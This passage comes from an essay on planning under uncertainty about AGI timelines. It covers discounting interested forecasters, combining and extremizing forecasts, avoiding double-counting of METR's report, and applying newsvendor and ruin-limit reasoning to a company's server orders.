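Leaders of AI companies also have inside knowledge and a stake, but Todd found their short-range forecasts only slightly too optimistic, so applying the same discount to AI would be a mistake. Their stake is a reason to expect their statements to depend less on whether AGI is here, but it can't show whether it is.

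People with a stake may also believe what they say. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, tried to distinguish sincere optimists from strategic ones. A sincere optimist should give a favorable recommendation and a high earnings forecast. But among analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares, those with more favorable recommendations gave lower earnings forecasts.

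Malmendier and Shanthikumar explain this by the analysts' two audiences. Small investors tend to follow recommendations without correcting for bias, so a favorable one brings in trades. Large investors do correct for it, and an analyst who publishes a bad earnings forecast risks losing their respect. Company managers like forecasts they can beat. By this measure, more than half of all analysts strategically distorted their advice. An analyst who had done so for a stock had a 62% chance of doing it again at the next opportunity, compared with 49% for one who hadn't, so past behavior helps only a little in deciding whom to trust.

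The claim that AGI is already here resembles an analyst's buy recommendation, since no later result can clearly prove it wrong. A revenue forecast or an order for servers is more like an earnings forecast, which can be checked against later results. Planners should therefore look for checkable numbers from the same speaker. For example, Andreessen predicted that developers would routinely supervise 100 to 400 helper bots by May 2027. Planners will learn more about his judgment from checking that prediction than from hearing another statement about AGI.

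A company may also choose a low number strategically, because it prefers a target it can easily reach. Having a stake doesn't always make a company exaggerate its progress. According to KSL, METR judged that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration. Findings deserve more weight when they surprise the people who make them. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it's unlikely that they simply found what they were looking for.

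### Combining other people's forecasts

The company can use a trial to learn what agents can do in December 2026. For its 2028 order, it needs to know whether the same event will have happened by the end of 2027, and other people's forecasts can help.

Few of them concern accounting. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027, and another gives 30%. The planners estimate that agents will be able to do two-day accounting jobs with 90% probability if a SAR exists by then, and with 30% probability if it doesn't. The first forecast then implies

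0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%

and the second implies 48%. One forecaster thinks a SAR twice as likely as the other does, but for the company's purposes they are much closer. Averaging the SAR forecasts directly would have produced a number about the wrong event.

Once forecasts concern the same event, a simple average is hard to beat. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts. In theory, giving more weight to forecasters with better records should be more accurate than weighting everyone equally, but in practice it is often less accurate. One reason is that people have to estimate the weights from past errors, and the estimates are poor when there are few past forecasts. In M4, a large forecasting competition, a simple average came third for yearly data.

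Even good weights may hardly change the combined forecast. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights have to differ surprisingly widely before they produce meaningfully different combined forecasts.

If the better of two forecasters says 60% and the other says 20%, equal weights give 40%, and giving the better forecaster 60% of the weight gives 44%. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* finds that variation in the forecasts themselves can easily be much larger than a difference like that. AGI forecasters have short records, so the company can use those records to leave out people who have done badly and weight the rest equally.

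Averaging helps most when forecasters know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An expert who sees one toss land heads should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts saw the same toss, their combined forecast should stay at 2/3. If they saw two different tosses land heads, it should be 3/4, which is higher than either expert's own forecast.

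Forecasting researchers call this shift away from the average and toward certainty "extremizing". The right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of close collaborators' forecasts needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need almost none, probably because they already reflect most of what the members know.

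AGI forecasts in late 2026 rely heavily on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report on Anthropic the biggest source for their new dates, and Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it also changed other experts' minds. Suppose four forecasters each moved from 30% to 60% after reading it. Someone who treated these as four independent discoveries would start at 30%, multiply the odds by 3.5 four times, and arrive at 98%. If the report was the only new evidence, the answer is still about 60%. The agreement has some value because it shows that four people interpreted the report the same way, but an error by METR would make all four forecasts wrong.

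To avoid counting the same evidence more than once, a company can group forecasts by their main evidence, average within each group, then average the groups. With four forecasts of 60% based on METR's report, one of 20% from a survey and one of 30% based on companies' records of real work, the plain average is 48%, while the average of the three groups is 37%. The company can group statements that AGI is here in the same way. Ten such statements, with no tests of an agent behind them, would raise its belief from 20% to 82% if it counted them as independent and gave each Andreessen's ratio of 1.33.

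### How many servers to buy

To decide how much to order, the company needs to know what ordering too much or too little would cost, as well as the probability. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys newspapers in the morning before she knows how many people will want one. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the number of servers to allocate to a computing job.

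Consider one more server on top of an order of Q. If demand turns out to be Q or less, the server stands idle and costs the company the surplus cost, h. If demand is higher, the server saves it the shortage cost, b. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is Q or less. The extra server is worth buying as long as

b × (1 − F(Q)) > h × F(Q)

The company should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at

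F(Q) = b / (b + h)

The company buys up to the demand level whose cumulative probability equals the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives this standard solution for any continuous demand.

Suppose a server costs $9,000 a year to rent and brings in $12,000, so each missing server costs $3,000 in lost profit. If the company can sublet a spare server for $8,000, each surplus server costs it $1,000. The ratio is then 3/(3 + 1), so the company should rent enough servers to meet the 75th percentile of demand. If it can't sublet at all, each surplus server costs $9,000 and the ratio is 3/(3 + 9), so with the same forecast of AI progress it should rent only enough for the 25th percentile.

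To see what Andreessen's statement is worth, suppose that demand in 2027 will be between 500 and 1,500 servers if the planners' event does not occur and between 1,500 and 5,500 if it does, with every value in each range equally likely.

| Chance that the event is true | Order if a surplus server costs $1,000 | Order if a surplus server costs $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, at the start | 1,440 | 810 |
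| 25%, after Andreessen's statement | 1,500 | 830 |
| 50%, after a successful trial | 3,500 | 1,000 |

His statement changes the order by about 4% at most. The trial more than doubles the order if the company can sublet its spare servers, but has much less effect if the company can't. The company might do better to negotiate the right to sublet before paying for better forecasts.

Past sales can mislead planners about demand. A company whose servers were full all year knows only that demand was at least as high as its capacity. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) studies cases like this, where records show sales but not the customers who left without buying. The company can reduce the problem cheaply by keeping a waiting list.

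### A separate limit for ruin

The newsvendor rule minimizes the *average* cost, so it accepts a small chance of disaster if the other outcomes are good enough. But a company that goes bankrupt can't make up the loss the following year. The loss may also be larger than planned, because if agents disappoint, many companies will have spare servers to sublet at the same time, and the $8,000 that the planners counted on may fall to $2,000.

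Suppose that happens and demand is only 500. With an order of 3,500, the company has 3,000 spare servers and loses $7,000 on each. It makes $1.5 million on the other 500, so its total loss is $19.5 million. If it can afford to lose only $10 million, its largest safe order is about 2,140 servers, even if the rule gives a higher number.

*Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation* (2022) solves a version of the problem that focuses on the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. This makes orders more cautious, but that average can still include a loss large enough to put the company out of business. A fixed limit on the loss is cruder but easier to enforce.

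### Which decisions can wait

The server order expires after a year, but other decisions are harder to undo. Some preparations are so cheap that the company shouldn't wait for better evidence. If a preparation costs C now and saves S only if the event happens, it is worth making when the event's probability exceeds C/S.

| Decision | Cost now | Saving if the event is true | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
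| Limit and record what agents can access | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% |
| Buy an option on 1,000 extra servers | $600,000 | $2 million | 30% |
| Close the training program for new accountants | $3 million | $4 million | 75% |

Andreessen's statement, which moved the belief from 20% to 25%, changes none of these decisions. The company should already be limiting its agents' access, and a successful trial would justify the option on servers. Nothing so far justifies closing the training program. Closing it is also the hardest decision to reverse, since rebuilding might take years, so even at 80% the planners should ask whether another three months of evidence would be more useful than an early start.

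Security and safety work usually belongs in the first row. Access controls take time to build, and a company that starts after its agents become dangerous is unprotected until it finishes. If the work takes nine months and the event could be a year away, the company has three months to start.

### Signals chosen in advance

In December the company can write down what would change its plan. It can specify that another investor's announcement that AGI is here would not be a reason to change it, and that trial results would. For example, it could repeat the trial every quarter with fresh jobs. If the agent finishes at least four of five, the company would buy the option on servers. If the agent fails two trials in a row, the company would cut its next order.

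Writing this down early matters because people find reasons to discount an inconvenient result once they have seen it. In a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that safety thresholds began as "if-then commitments", in which a company agrees beforehand to do one thing if another happens. He accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, because unchangeable rules would have to be weak from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening them when the triggering event is already approaching, and he thinks companies should honor a threshold even when they believe the case shouldn't count.

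Planners should also decide, before they see a measurement, how likely it must be that the threshold has been passed before they act. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace, and METR's estimate for the AECI was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty loosely follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. A company that acts only when its best estimate passes two would wait, while one that acts at a 25% chance would already be preparing.

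The signal must also come early enough to act on. If a company needs six months to improve its security and might notice four months late that a threshold has been crossed, it should set its own trigger well below the level at which it needs the protection.

### Objections to the procedure

The most obvious complaint is that the planners invented their numbers. Nobody can measure the chance that Andreessen would have called the models AGI if they weren't. If the planners change that one guess from 60% to 40%, his statement raises their belief to 33%, and with cheap subletting the best order rises from 1,500 servers to 2,500.

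But a manager who refuses to write down a probability still has to order some number of servers. If she orders 3,500 with the costs above, she is acting as if the event had a 50% chance, and nobody can question that assumption because she hasn't stated it. Writing down the numbers also shows which guesses matter. The access controls are worth buying at any probability above 5%, so the planners can approve them without debating Andreessen's claim. For the servers, they can run a larger trial. If they know only part of the demand distribution, *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) offers methods they can use, which also allow for a limited budget.

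Companies that build frontier models face a more serious difficulty because they influence the date they are forecasting. An accounting software company can ignore its own influence, but suppose a leading laboratory thinks a SAR has a 40% chance of arriving next year if it expands its research and 30% if it doesn't. If it cites the 40% as its reason to expand, it is treating the ten points added by its own decision as if they were outside its control. It should state both probabilities and count the added risk as a reason not to expand.

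Forecasts can also prevent the events they predict. Lifland and colleagues call for a slowdown in the same post where they predict a SAR in 2027, and a slowdown becomes more likely as more people believe the prediction. The planners should therefore revise their probability of a slowdown when governments or laboratories act.

The newsvendor rule also leaves out rivals. If three companies each plan for half the market, together they will have capacity for one and a half markets, and at least one will have idle servers even if AGI arrives on time. Rivals can also make shortages more expensive. If customers who can't get service leave for a competitor, and this adds $6,000 to the cost of each missing server, the ratio becomes 9/(9 + 1). At a 25% belief and with cheap subletting, the best order then rises from 1,500 servers to 3,900, far above the company's limit for ruin. Competition can push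 a company toward a bet it can't afford to lose, which is another reason to set the limit before looking at what rivals have bought.

Finally, a company can use uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. It may call every decision a hedge, commission another trial each quarter and never spend any money. Mowshowitz's advice that a plan should work for both early and late dates guards against this, because a plan to "monitor developments" fails if decisive events come early. A real hedge has a budget, a person responsible for it and a date by which that person must act or explain why the signal hasn't appeared. A company that spends three quarters monitoring before it starts nine months of security work could have finished the work in that time.
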